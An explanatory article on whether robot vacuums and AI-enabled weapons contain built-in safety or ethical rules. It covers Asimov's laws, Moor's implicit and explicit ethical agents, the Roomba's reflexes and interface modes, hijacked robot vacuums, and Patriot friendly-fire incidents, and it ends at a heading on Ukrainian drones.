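# Whether home robots and AI weapons contain built-in ethical or safety rules, and how such rules could be programmed

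## What counts as a built-in rule

A built-in rule is a limit that a robot or weapon applies through its own hardware, software or trained AI model while it runs. For example, a robot vacuum may have a built-in rule to stop at the top of a staircase. A line in the manual telling the owner to keep the vacuum away from stairs is also a safety rule, but it isn't built in because it relies on the owner to follow it.

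People who assume that robots carry ethical rules are usually thinking of the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov published in March 1942 in a short story called "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders, except orders that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either of the first two. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which protects humanity as a whole and takes priority over the other three. The Laws were a storytelling device. In the stories they are built into each robot's "positronic brain", an invented component, and most of the plots involve Laws that conflict or misfire.

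Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made both the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner for the home, and the PackBot, a small tracked military robot that a person steers from a distance. (The company gave up its military division in 2016, according to an interview book from Packt.) Asked whether iRobot's machines followed Asimov's laws, Brooks replied, "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Singer, 2009), quotes this reply and adds that armed forces, which pay for much of robotics research, do not want the laws in their robots. A force that arms a drone with a missile does not want it to follow the First Law. Nor does it want a robot that obeys any human, including the enemy, or one that protects itself when it was sent to take a risk in place of a soldier.

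Singer also quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who complained that the Laws are in English and asked how anyone would program that. Engineers now run some robots with AI models that take instructions in English, so a person could type in the Laws, but it is still unclear whether that would reliably control what the robot does. Few people seem to have tried. Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast on human-robot interaction, says that barely anybody has ever put the Laws into a robot. Becher, in *The Three Laws of Robotics Explained*, an article updated in March 2026, reports that real robots still do not widely carry them.

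The design researcher Donald Norman made the opposite claim, that many machines already have key aspects of the Laws "hard-wired into them". Norman (2004), in *The Future of Robots*, a chapter of the book *Emotional Design*, gives everyday examples: lift doors with sensors that stop them closing on people, robot mowers that back away from whatever they bump into, and industrial robots that halt when a detector picks up someone nearby. The rescue-robot specialist Robin Murphy, on the website of the research centre CRASAR, recalls a robotics researcher who also told the press that a robot met the First Law.

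Brooks and Norman disagree about what counts as having a law, not about any sensor or circuit. Norman counts a machine as having a law if its behaviour fits the law, while Brooks seems to require the law itself to be inside the machine. To decide which standard is right for a given machine, it helps to know where in a machine a rule could be.

### The control loop and four places for a rule

A robot runs on a control loop. Its sensors take readings, such as a distance, a voltage or a camera image. Its control software turns those readings into commands, which motors, brakes or a firing circuit carry out. The sensors then take new readings, which reflect the effects of those actions, and the loop repeats, typically many times a second. Engineers call the steps sense, decide and act, though "decide" may mean only comparing one number with another.

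That middle step can do very little. The walking robots that made Brooks famous had little computing power and built no map of their surroundings. Make:'s *Maker Birthdays* (2010) calls them "solely sense-act" and traces the Roomba back to the same approach. This partly explains the "can't". The First Law depends on the concepts of human beings, injury and inaction. If a loop runs almost directly from bump sensor to wheel motor, nothing in it represents those concepts, so the robot can't apply the law.

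Rules for robots sit in four places, and only three of them are in the machine.

The simplest built-in rule is a hardware interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action unless some condition holds. Michigan Tech's *Safety*, a teaching page on robot arms, describes two examples, light curtains and presence-sensing mats. A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening. When someone's arm breaks a beam, a circuit stops the robot, and the program that plans the robot's movements cannot override it. The page opens with Asimov's Laws, which it says are true of robotics today. In the workshop it describes, a mat with a switch in it enforces the First Law, which forbids robots to harm people.

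The next kind of rule is a limit in the control software, which caps, changes or cancels a command. Norman gives the example of a Mercedes whose driver stamps on the brake pedal quickly but only halfway. The software treats the speed of the stamp as a sign of an emergency and applies the brakes in full. It overrides the driver's literal order to protect the driver, which is roughly the exception that Asimov wrote into the Second Law.

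When an AI model controls a robot, a rule can also be part of the model's trained behaviour or its written instructions. The model learns its behaviour from large amounts of data, and engineers then steer it partly with text. According to Becher, Google DeepMind's AutoRT system included prompts instructing robots to avoid tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. No line of code enforces such a prompt, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it. DeepMind evidently did not rely on prompts alone, because AutoRT also had automatic force limits and a physical kill switch.

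The last place a rule can be is outside the machine, in the laws, policies and contracts that bind the people who make and use it. Norman describes a home robot that its maker sold for reading books to children and patrolling the house, with stern instructions never to use it near children or leave it unattended in the house. The rule is strict, but nothing in the robot applies it. Several well-known sets of "laws of robotics" also apply to people rather than being built into robots. In 2011, two British research councils published five principles for designers, builders and users, which treat robots as tools for which humans are responsible. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks offers laws for companies that sell robots, such as a warning against making a robot look cleverer than it is.

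In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) distinguishes the ethical systems inside robots from the ethics of the people who design and use them, arguing that a good robot ethics has to deal with both. Rules for people can lead to safeguards in machines. Norman credits liability law for the many safeguards on ordinary machines, since a maker who expects to pay for injuries will fit sensors. But a legal duty becomes a built-in rule only when an engineer builds it into the machine, and that has to be checked separately.

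### Safe by design, or able to reason about norms

The philosopher James Moor gave the dispute between Brooks and Norman its standard vocabulary, in an article of 2006 for the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. An implicit ethical agent, in Moor's terms, is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into the way it works. Moor's examples are the cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near and the cash machine that checks the account and caps the day's withdrawals. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, says that such agents perform automatic actions in fixed situations. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, or at least acts as if it had them. It identifies ethically relevant information across many situations, adjusts its principles to fit, and can work out a resolution when two of them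 conflict. (Moor's scheme has two further classes, for machines that merely have ethical effects, as a watch does by getting its owner to appointments on time, and for full moral agents such as adult humans.)

Moor summarises the difference by saying that an explicit agent acts *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) places Asimov's robots in the explicit class because they consult their laws before acting, and calls a sophisticated machine of that kind futuristic. Lift doors and mowers therefore act according to part of the First Law, as Norman said, but Brooks was also right that no Roomba acts from it.

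Moor conceded in 2007 that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may in some cases be only one of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik go further in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (2018). They object that Moor sorts machines by their internal reasoning, which in complex systems is often too opaque to inspect, and that he never says exactly what "ethical" means. They replace ethical theory with a concrete set of expectations about behaviour, and they judge machines from the position of an outside observer. On their account, a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate it. It counts as explicit in a given situation only if a theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory does, and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those actions.

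Their example of a robot floor cleaner shows the reason for requiring that a machine be able to fail. Suppose the maker cannot guarantee that the cleaner will never push a toddler down the stairs. The maker can sell it as an implicit machine, with a clear notice that someone must supervise it, and if a child falls, the blame goes to the developers or the parents. Or the maker can try to build a cleaner that predicts the consequences of its movements and generally avoids the dangerous ones. That cleaner might well be safer, but it still comes without a guarantee, because no one can list in advance every situation that could arise in an open environment such as a house. Judgement is useful precisely in the cases the designers could not foresee, as when a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule to avoid a serious crash, and no one can certify beforehand how the machine will behave in those cases.

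The two accounts can classify the same machine differently. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class a vehicle fitted with the ethical governor as implicit. The governor, a design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is a component that permits a weapon to use force only if encoded legal constraints are met. A reader of Moor could argue that the vehicle is explicit, because the software represents the constraints as constraints. For anyone examining a product, the label matters less than the two kinds of evidence behind it. The complaint about opacity is strong against large trained models but weak against an interlock or a coded limit, which a person can check in the circuit diagram or source code. Scholars still use Moor's classes, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses them against the European Union's AI Act.

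### Three questions for any machine

This raises three questions about a particular machine and a norm, meaning any statement of what must, may or must not be done.

1. Does something in the machine change its behaviour when the norm applies?
2. Does the machine represent the norm itself, or only a stand-in such as "floor missing"?
3. Who can turn the rule off?

A built-in rule must change how the machine behaves, so a manual or a warning sticker does not count. Being too weak to do harm does not count either. Norman remarked in 2004 that most home robots were too underpowered to hurt anyone. That made them safe, but their motors were equally weak whether or not a child was in the way, so the robots were not following a rule about children.

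An inspector could use the question about stand-ins to apply Moor's distinction. Norman twice lists the sensor that keeps a robot vacuum from falling down stairs, under the First Law as protection for people and under the Third as protection for the vacuum. Both readings are fair, because the sensor detects only that the floor has dropped away, and the purpose was only in the designer's mind. A stand-in is often more dependable than an attempt to program the norm itself, but it fails in situations where following it doesn't satisfy the norm.

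A kill switch stops the machine, while an override turns off a rule and leaves the machine running. Brooks notes that most robots need a kill switch. Norman observes that people can usually override a safety system, and that this has caused many accidents in trains, aircraft and factories.

A lift door shows how the questions work. If a passenger presses the button for the fifth floor while someone stands in the doorway, the sensor registers an obstruction, the door stays open and the lift does not move. The machine's behaviour therefore changes when the norm "do not crush people" applies. However, the machine represents only "doorway blocked", so it treats a suitcase and a child alike, and it does not respond to a person the sensor misses. The passenger cannot switch the rule off from inside the lift, but a technician with access to the controller can. By these tests the lift has a real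 built-in rule, though an implicit one that uses a blocked doorway as a stand-in for a person in danger. The rule's strength depends partly on who can access the controller.

Whether a weapon needs a built-in rule about lawful targets depends largely on who selects them. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The PackBot, which a person steers throughout, is neither. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can judge whether a target is lawful, so the weapon may not need a rule for this. With an autonomous weapon, either something inside the weapon has to make that judgment, or people have to make it beforehand by choosing where, when and against what they activate the weapon.

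## Checking a robot vacuum: what its software prevents

The Roomba is a convenient robot for examining these three questions because iRobot has published a good deal about how it works. *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass), an iRobot patent that dates back to a June 2001 filing, describes the sensors and control program of a round cleaning robot. iRobot's Open Interface specification (2015) lists the commands a programmer can use to take control of a Roomba 600. The patent describes a preferred design, which may differ from the code in the robots sold, while the specification covers a machine that people could buy.

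### What sets off each reflex

The bumper is the crudest protection. In the patent, it is a movable strip across the front of the robot with a sensor near each end. When the robot hits something, the strip moves and triggers one or both sensors, and the software estimates the angle of contact from the time between the two signals. The robot then turns to a random new heading, typically between 90 and 270 degrees from the object. Jones and Mass note that the robot cannot distinguish a wall from any other solid obstacle, so it responds to a baby as it would to a chair leg. Because the robot reacts only after contact, the bumper stops it from continuing to push but doesn't prevent the collision. The patent's robot cruises at about 30 centimetres a second, and a bump at that speed is usually harmless.

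The robot has to detect stairs before it reaches them, so four infrared cliff sensors on its shell point down at the floor. Each sensor emits light and measures the reflection. If the reflection disappears, the software treats the floor as missing and rotates the robot until the reflection returns. If the sensors detect a drop for too long, the robot may shut itself off. Because the sensors measure reflected light rather than depth, a very dark carpet can trigger the same response.

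A wheel-drop sensor detects when a wheel no longer has floor under it. This can happen at the edge of a stair, but Jones and Mass also list lamp bases, high thresholds and piles of cords, which the robot can climb and then get stuck on. The robot briefly runs its wheels backwards, then stops them, and carries on if the wheel is back on the floor within two seconds. Jones and Mass class this as an "escape" behaviour, one that keeps the robot from getting trapped. Lifting a running robot also triggers the sensor, so this response presumably protects fingers too.

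The software detects a jam by motor current, which rises when something blocks the motor. For the brush motor, the patent describes a counter that goes up each time the program finds the motor at its limit and down each time it doesn't. A count of 600 corresponds to one second of constant stall. If the count passes 600 and is still rising, the robot turns in place to pull itself free. In a worse jam, the software cuts power to the brush, the robot makes "panic" turns one, four and seven seconds later, and the brush restarts after 13 seconds. Each bad jam adds to a running total, and the robot stops altogether when the total passes a threshold. The software responds to a carpet tassel and somebody's hair in much the same way, because it detects only the stall and not what caused it.

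Newer vacuums add a laser scanner, a camera or both to steer around things without touching them. A laser scanner measures distances, which the software uses to build a map of surfaces. With a camera, a trained model can also sort objects in the picture into categories such as "cable" or "shoe". The Romo, a vacuum that the drone maker DJI released in 2025, has obstacle-detection imaging and a pair of fisheye cameras that draw on the company's drones, according to PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026). Of a vacuum's sensors, only a camera with such a model could support a category like "person" or "pet", but it also puts a networked camera in the living room. It is less dependable than a cliff sensor, because a trained model will sometimes mislabel or miss an object, and the vacuum then has to rely on its bumper.

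### How a reflex overrides cleaning

A sensor can't protect anything if the cleaning program keeps commanding the wheels to drive, so the software needs a way to resolve the conflict. *Don't Fear the Robot* (Jones, 2020), an essay by the Roomba's co-inventor Joe Jones, explains the solution with a simplified robot that has only two behaviours, Cruise and Escape. Cruise uses no sensor input and constantly outputs a command to drive forward. Escape takes its input from the bumper. It outputs a command to spin right after a collision on the left, a command to spin left after a collision on the right, and nothing if there is no collision. When both behaviours send commands at the same moment, code called an arbiter passes on the one with the higher priority, which is always Escape's.

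The designers set the order of priorities in advance, so the software doesn't have to weigh cleaning against a collision. The full program has more behaviours, and the patent gives cliff avoidance "immediate precedence over all other behaviors". It all runs on what Jones and Mass call an inexpensive low-end microcontroller, with 16 kilobytes of memory for the program and 256 bytes for the data it uses while running. Jones says observers invariably imagine something far more complicated, with intentions and intricate plans.

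The idea of running simple behaviours side by side comes from the 1980s. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed the subsumption architecture. Most roboticists at the time divided a control program by function, such as sensing, mapping and planning, and the robot could not move until every part worked. Brooks divided it into layers that each produce a complete behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the one above that sends it towards distant places that look reachable. All the layers run at once. A higher layer can suppress a signal in a lower one and substitute its own, but the lower layer keeps running. Its output gets through again whenever the higher layer produces nothing in time.

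In the lowest layer of Brooks's robot, a module called Collide checks the sonar readings for objects directly ahead and, if it finds one, sends a halt signal to the module that drives the robot forward. The wandering layer replaces the lowest layer's heading but does not affect the halt signal, so the robot still stops for obstacles while pursuing some larger goal. The robot roamed a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting any moving or fixed obstacles. Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow, and that a fast one or a very cluttered room might have caused a collision.

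This design's order of priority is wrong for a safety rule, though. The higher layers, which carry out the robot's tasks, can overrule the lower ones, which protect it. The halt signal gets through only because nobody connected a wire to suppress it. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, reports an objection by the researcher Hartley that a low level should sometimes override the higher ones. The Roomba's arbiter allows this because it uses a list of priorities, and the designers can put the reflexes at the top.

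### Safe mode and Full mode

The Open Interface provides the best evidence of what happens to these reflexes when someone replaces iRobot's cleaning program with their own. A programmer can connect a computer to a small round socket under a Roomba 600's snap-off plastic guard and send it commands. Each command is a number, followed by data if needed. The Create 2, a Roomba-based robot for teaching, uses the same interface, and iRobot's education website offers the specification, *Create 2 Open Interface Spec*, as advanced course material.

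The number 128 starts the interface in Passive mode. In this mode the programmer can read the sensors and start iRobot's own cleaning cycles, but cannot drive the motors directly. The number 131 switches to Safe mode, which gives the programmer full control of the robot with three exceptions. The robot stops all its motors and drops back to Passive mode if:

- a cliff sensor detects a drop while the robot is moving forward, or moving backward in a tight turn;
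- any wheel drops;
- someone plugs in a powered charger.

These rules are fully built in. A drive command cannot override them, and after one stops the robot, the program has to request control again before it can move a wheel.

Safe mode's stop conditions cover less than its name suggests. If a program reverses the robot in a straight line towards a staircase, the cliff condition does not apply, and the software stops the motors only once a wheel has dropped. Bumps do not stop the motors, even though the robot reports bumps and wheel drops in the same byte of data. The robot also reports excess current in the wheels and brushes, but this does not stop the motors either. A program in Safe mode can therefore drive a Roomba into a skirting board or an ankle at up to half a metre a second and keep the wheels turning. To prevent this, the programmer has to write code that reads the bumper and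 stops the robot. The code would be short and could react quickly, since the readings update every 15 milliseconds, during which a robot at top speed moves less than a centimetre. But this rule would come from the programmer, who might carelessly leave it out.

Full mode removes the three remaining stops. iRobot says it "shuts off the cliff, wheel-drop and internal charger safety features", and the robot then executes any command it receives, even one that takes it over an edge. The command that turns on Full mode is a single number, 132, with no accompanying data, so it can't include a password.

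iRobot presumably did this because students and researchers sometimes need to run the wheels with the robot propped up on a bench, which Safe mode would not allow. The override is also narrower than it sounds. An owner who presses the Clean button never goes near it, and if a program starts one of iRobot's own cleaning cycles, the interface returns to Passive mode. Still, the plastic guard is the main obstacle between a stranger and the command. The person sending it need not be in the room either, because iRobot's instructions allow for a desktop computer that controls the robot over a wireless network.

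### What standards and EU law require

The main product standard for vacuum cleaners is IEC 60335-2-2, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An amendment (IEC, 2006) extended it to automatic battery-powered cleaners almost four years after the first Roomba went on sale. The current eighth edition, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (IEC, 2026), follows a seventh edition from 2019. The European standards body CENELEC published its own version, also titled *Household and similar electrical appliances*, in November 2023.

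These documents treat a robot vacuum mainly as an electrical appliance. The clause headings of a superseded edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2016), include access to live parts, heating, leakage current and resistance to moisture. Standards in this family also have a clause on mechanical hazards, but their main purpose is to prevent electrocution and fire. A vacuum could meet all these requirements and still let a stranger control its movements.

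ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2014, comes closer to what people imagine when they ask about robot safety rules. It covers three groups of personal care robots: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. Under the standard, makers should first design a hazard out, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings to the user only for what remains. That order favours built-in rules over manuals. But a floor cleaner does not clearly belong to any of the three groups, and the IEC standard is the one written for it.

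The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) goes further on software. From 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the first printed text), manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence when someone modifies that software or its configuration. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A command like 132, which turns off safety features without checking who sent it, would be hard to justify under those requirements.

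However, the regulation exempts household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives already cover them. A vacuum with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so most new models seem to fall outside the regulation. Its duty to keep evidence of tampering with safety software will therefore mostly apply to machines other than robot vacuums, the robots people are most likely to own. Since August 2025, the radio rules have had their own cybersecurity requirements for internet-connected devices, including the protection of personal data.

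### A sleeping woman, a chased dog and 7,000 cameras

In January 2015, a robot vacuum caught the hair of a 52-year-old woman sleeping on the floor of her home in Changwon, South Korea, and emergency workers had to free her, according to newspaper reports the following month. The reflexes described above are little help here, because hair does not push a bumper back and there was no drop in the floor. A jam detector might have stopped the brush, but if the software had followed the procedure in iRobot's patent, it would have started the brush again 13 seconds later.

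The obvious missing rule is "keep the brush away from people", which would require a way to detect a person lying down. A simpler rule that doesn't involve detecting people would also have helped. After a serious jam, the brush would stay off until someone pressed a button. The drawback is that the vacuum would stop cleaning whenever a tassel jammed the brush, and the patent's designers wanted a robot that could free itself.

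In the later incidents, people gave orders to robots that weren't theirs. In May 2024 strangers took over several Deebot X2 vacuums, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, in American homes. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) recounts that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like snatches of a voice coming from his vacuum and saw in the Ecovacs app that someone outside the household was using its live camera and remote control. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while the hackers shouted abuse through its speakers, and that five days later one in El Paso played racial slurs until its owners unplugged it. Security researchers had already told Ecovacs of significant flaws in its robots and app, according to Android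 Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024).

The Los Angeles vacuum could chase the dog without breaking any of its protective rules, such as those against falling down the stairs or jamming its brush. As far as the reports show, it didn't hit the dog. To apply a rule against chasing, the software would have to represent an animal and the robot's movement relative to it, which takes much more than detecting a missing floor. Above all, the vacuum lacked an effective check on who was controlling it.

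DJI's Romo failed the same way in February 2026, on a much larger scale. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted the security token that identified him as his vacuum's owner. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to their live cameras, microphones and floor plans. A post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the number above 10,000 and says that the flaw also gave control of the robots' movements. Azdoufal reported the flaw and did not exploit it.

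The vacuums and their owners' apps exchange messages through a server called a broker, which should send each user only the messages about that user's own device. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* explains that DJI's broker lacked this basic rule, so anyone who had logged in with one device could read the traffic of the others. Using only a serial number, Azdoufal found a journalist's Romo in another country, saw that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80%, and produced an accurate map of the house. The encryption of the communications was intact, according to TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums*, but it couldn't prevent this because it keeps out eavesdroppers on the connection, and Azdoufal was a logged-in customer.

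DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it, but the first patch had not reached all of the company's servers, so thousands of vacuums were still reporting in when Azdoufal gave a journalist a demonstration (DroneXL, 2026). Another flaw, still open on 17 February, let users bypass the rule requiring a security code to view their own Romo's camera stream (DroneXL, 2026).

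### Does the vacuum pass?

The Roomba has built-in rules that change its behaviour, including rules against driving off an edge, pushing on after a collision and continuing to run when jammed. These rules are easy to check because iRobot's *Roomba 400 Series Service Manual* lists built-in tests for the bumpers, cliff sensors and wheel drop, which a technician can use to find out whether a sensor behind a rule still works.

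The vacuum always detects problems through indirect signs, such as a lost reflection, a moved bumper or a stalled motor. This makes it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, though barely an ethical one, since most of its automatic responses would be useful even in an empty house. A camera and a trained model could support a rule about people or animals, and researchers have built a prototype, LADYBIRD, that stops for ladybirds. In the vacuums examined here, though, obstacle recognition mainly helps the robot keep moving and avoid mishaps.

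The vacuum does worst at controlling who can turn its rules off. On a Roomba 600, anyone with a cable and the specification can disable the stair protection. The Romo's rule about who could use the camera depended on a server that the owner could not inspect or repair. Asimov's Second Law would not have helped, because the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums did obey human beings but had no effective rule about which human beings to obey.

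## Checking an AI-enabled weapon: what its software restrains

iRobot publishes the number that turns off a Roomba's stair protection. Arms makers publish nothing comparable about missiles or attack drones, so what outsiders know about the restraints in them comes mainly from accident inquiries, official testimony and wreckage. This evidence covers three kinds of system: defensive weapons with an automatic mode, munitions and drones that home in on a target by themselves, and software that recommends targets to people.

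### What the machine decides and what people decide

Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that protects a warship against missiles in their last seconds of flight. The crew decides when to turn on its automatic mode, in which it detects fast objects closing on the ship, tracks them and fires without anyone approving each burst. Aegis, the US Navy's larger air-defence system, connects a ship's radar to long-range missiles. Its crew prepares if-then rules about which moving objects on the radar count as threats, and chooses whether a match only alerts an operator or starts an engagement. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a hardware interlock on these ships, a key-operated switch that someone must turn before any weapon can fire.

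Patriot, the US Army's mobile missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, is much better documented. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the computer finds and classifies an airborne object, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls weapons "human-supervised" if they engage targets by themselves while an operator can watch and halt them, which fits Patriot's automatic mode.

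Patriot's engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and a computer can more easily misidentify objects. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" there because they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for an operator to take part in every step.

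A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target. Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and dives at their source. People choose the area and the type of emitter, and the munition selects which radar to attack. Other munitions send video to an operator, who marks a target, and the software then flies the last part of the route. Drone makers on both sides of the war in Ukraine want this feature because jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone gets close.

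The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is software, not a weapon. In a demonstration described by ABC 17 News, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed it identifying possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. The software influences which targets people look at, but people decide whether to strike. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and AI that controls it. By its official description, Maven only supports the kill chain.

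### The restraints and who sets them

Public documents describe six kinds of restraint in such systems.

| Restraint | What the machine does | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Target categories | Compares sensor readings with stored descriptions and ignores whatever does not match | The descriptions |
| Area and time limits | Compares its position and clock with stored limits and breaks off outside them | The boundary and the deadline |
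| Friend-or-foe identification | Sends a coded radio challenge and treats a correct reply as friendly | The codes, and working equipment at both ends |
| Operator veto | Waits for approval, or fires unless someone objects | The decision, in the time available |
| Abort | Ends an attack after launch when a command arrives | The command, over a working link |
| Self-destruct | Destroys the munition after a miss or a set time | The conditions, usually at the design stage |

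Some weapons have built-in safety rules. The land-based version of Phalanx, for example, fires shells that burst in the air if they miss, so that fewer fall on people below. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, calls for area and time limits, and the Congressional Research Service explains that a weapon unable to keep within them should stop the engagement or ask its operator for further input.

But in nearly every row, a person supplies what the machine compares against or waits for. For example, a boundary protects a village only if the person drawing it leaves the village out. If an officer draws it around the village, the same software confines the attack to the village just as reliably.

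None of the six restraints tests whether an attack is proportionate. Such a test would have to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then determine whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage. Armed forces do use software to estimate how many civilians a strike might harm, but a commander decides whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

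The closest thing to an exception comes from the US campaign against Iran in 2026. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon is reportedly using AI there to recommend hundreds of targets, rank them, and even evaluate whether the targeting is legal. If that is right, the legal evaluation acts as a restraint only if the system withholds targets that fail it, and the public reports do not describe such a block.

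Secrecy limits this finding a good deal, because a weapon could contain a check for civilians that no outsider has heard of. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, released only a short summary of its Patriot study, and the full report is classified. Senior US officials have not confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

There is weak evidence against that. The Board's members knew far more about Patriot than the public does, and they recommended more control by operators. When critics accuse the Pentagon of letting AI choose whom to kill, officials reply that humans make the decisions. If the software had its own test of proportionality, they would probably mention it. Neither point rules out a secret system, and neither is strong evidence about countries that publish less than the United States.

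### How a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado

The best public account of these restraints at work is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British inquiry. Late on 22 March 2003 (23 March in Kuwait), a US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through another battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that the computer was in charge.

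Two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It based this on the track's flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

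One of the criteria was the absence of a friendly reply. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends an aircraft a radio signal that the aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The battery sent an encrypted signal, called Mode 4, and got no answer. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, but the inquiry found that it had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen had checked their switches and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

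The coalition's aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. Poor communications may have been the reason. (If the Tornado's equipment had lost all power it presumably could not have answered in Mode 1 either, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.)

The crew's screen now showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

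The inquiry named eight contributing factors, including the criteria, the IFF failures, the battery's isolation, its crew's training, the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and misleading instructions for flying without IFF. US Central Command placed more emphasis on the aircraft's role. Its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the battery crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement.

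So the crew and the computer both did what others had prepared them to do. The system did have a restraint on friendly fire, since the inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But that restraint depended on a transponder that could fail without warning, and the computer treated the lack of a reply as evidence that the track was hostile.

The Defense Science Board also found that the transponder system, Mode 4, had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The Board explained that even rare errors mattered because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The roughly 60 Patriot units deployed had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so an error rate of one in a million could still kill several crews.

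After the Tornado, commanders added their own restraint by keeping the launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and a battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18, which the missile destroyed.

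The two aircraft accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18%, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This rule restricted the crews without changing the software. It nearly took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

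The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script. He is sceptical of the official requirement for "positive human control", which in his experience can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in during the brief moment when it is wrong.

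### Drones in Ukraine that choose the final target

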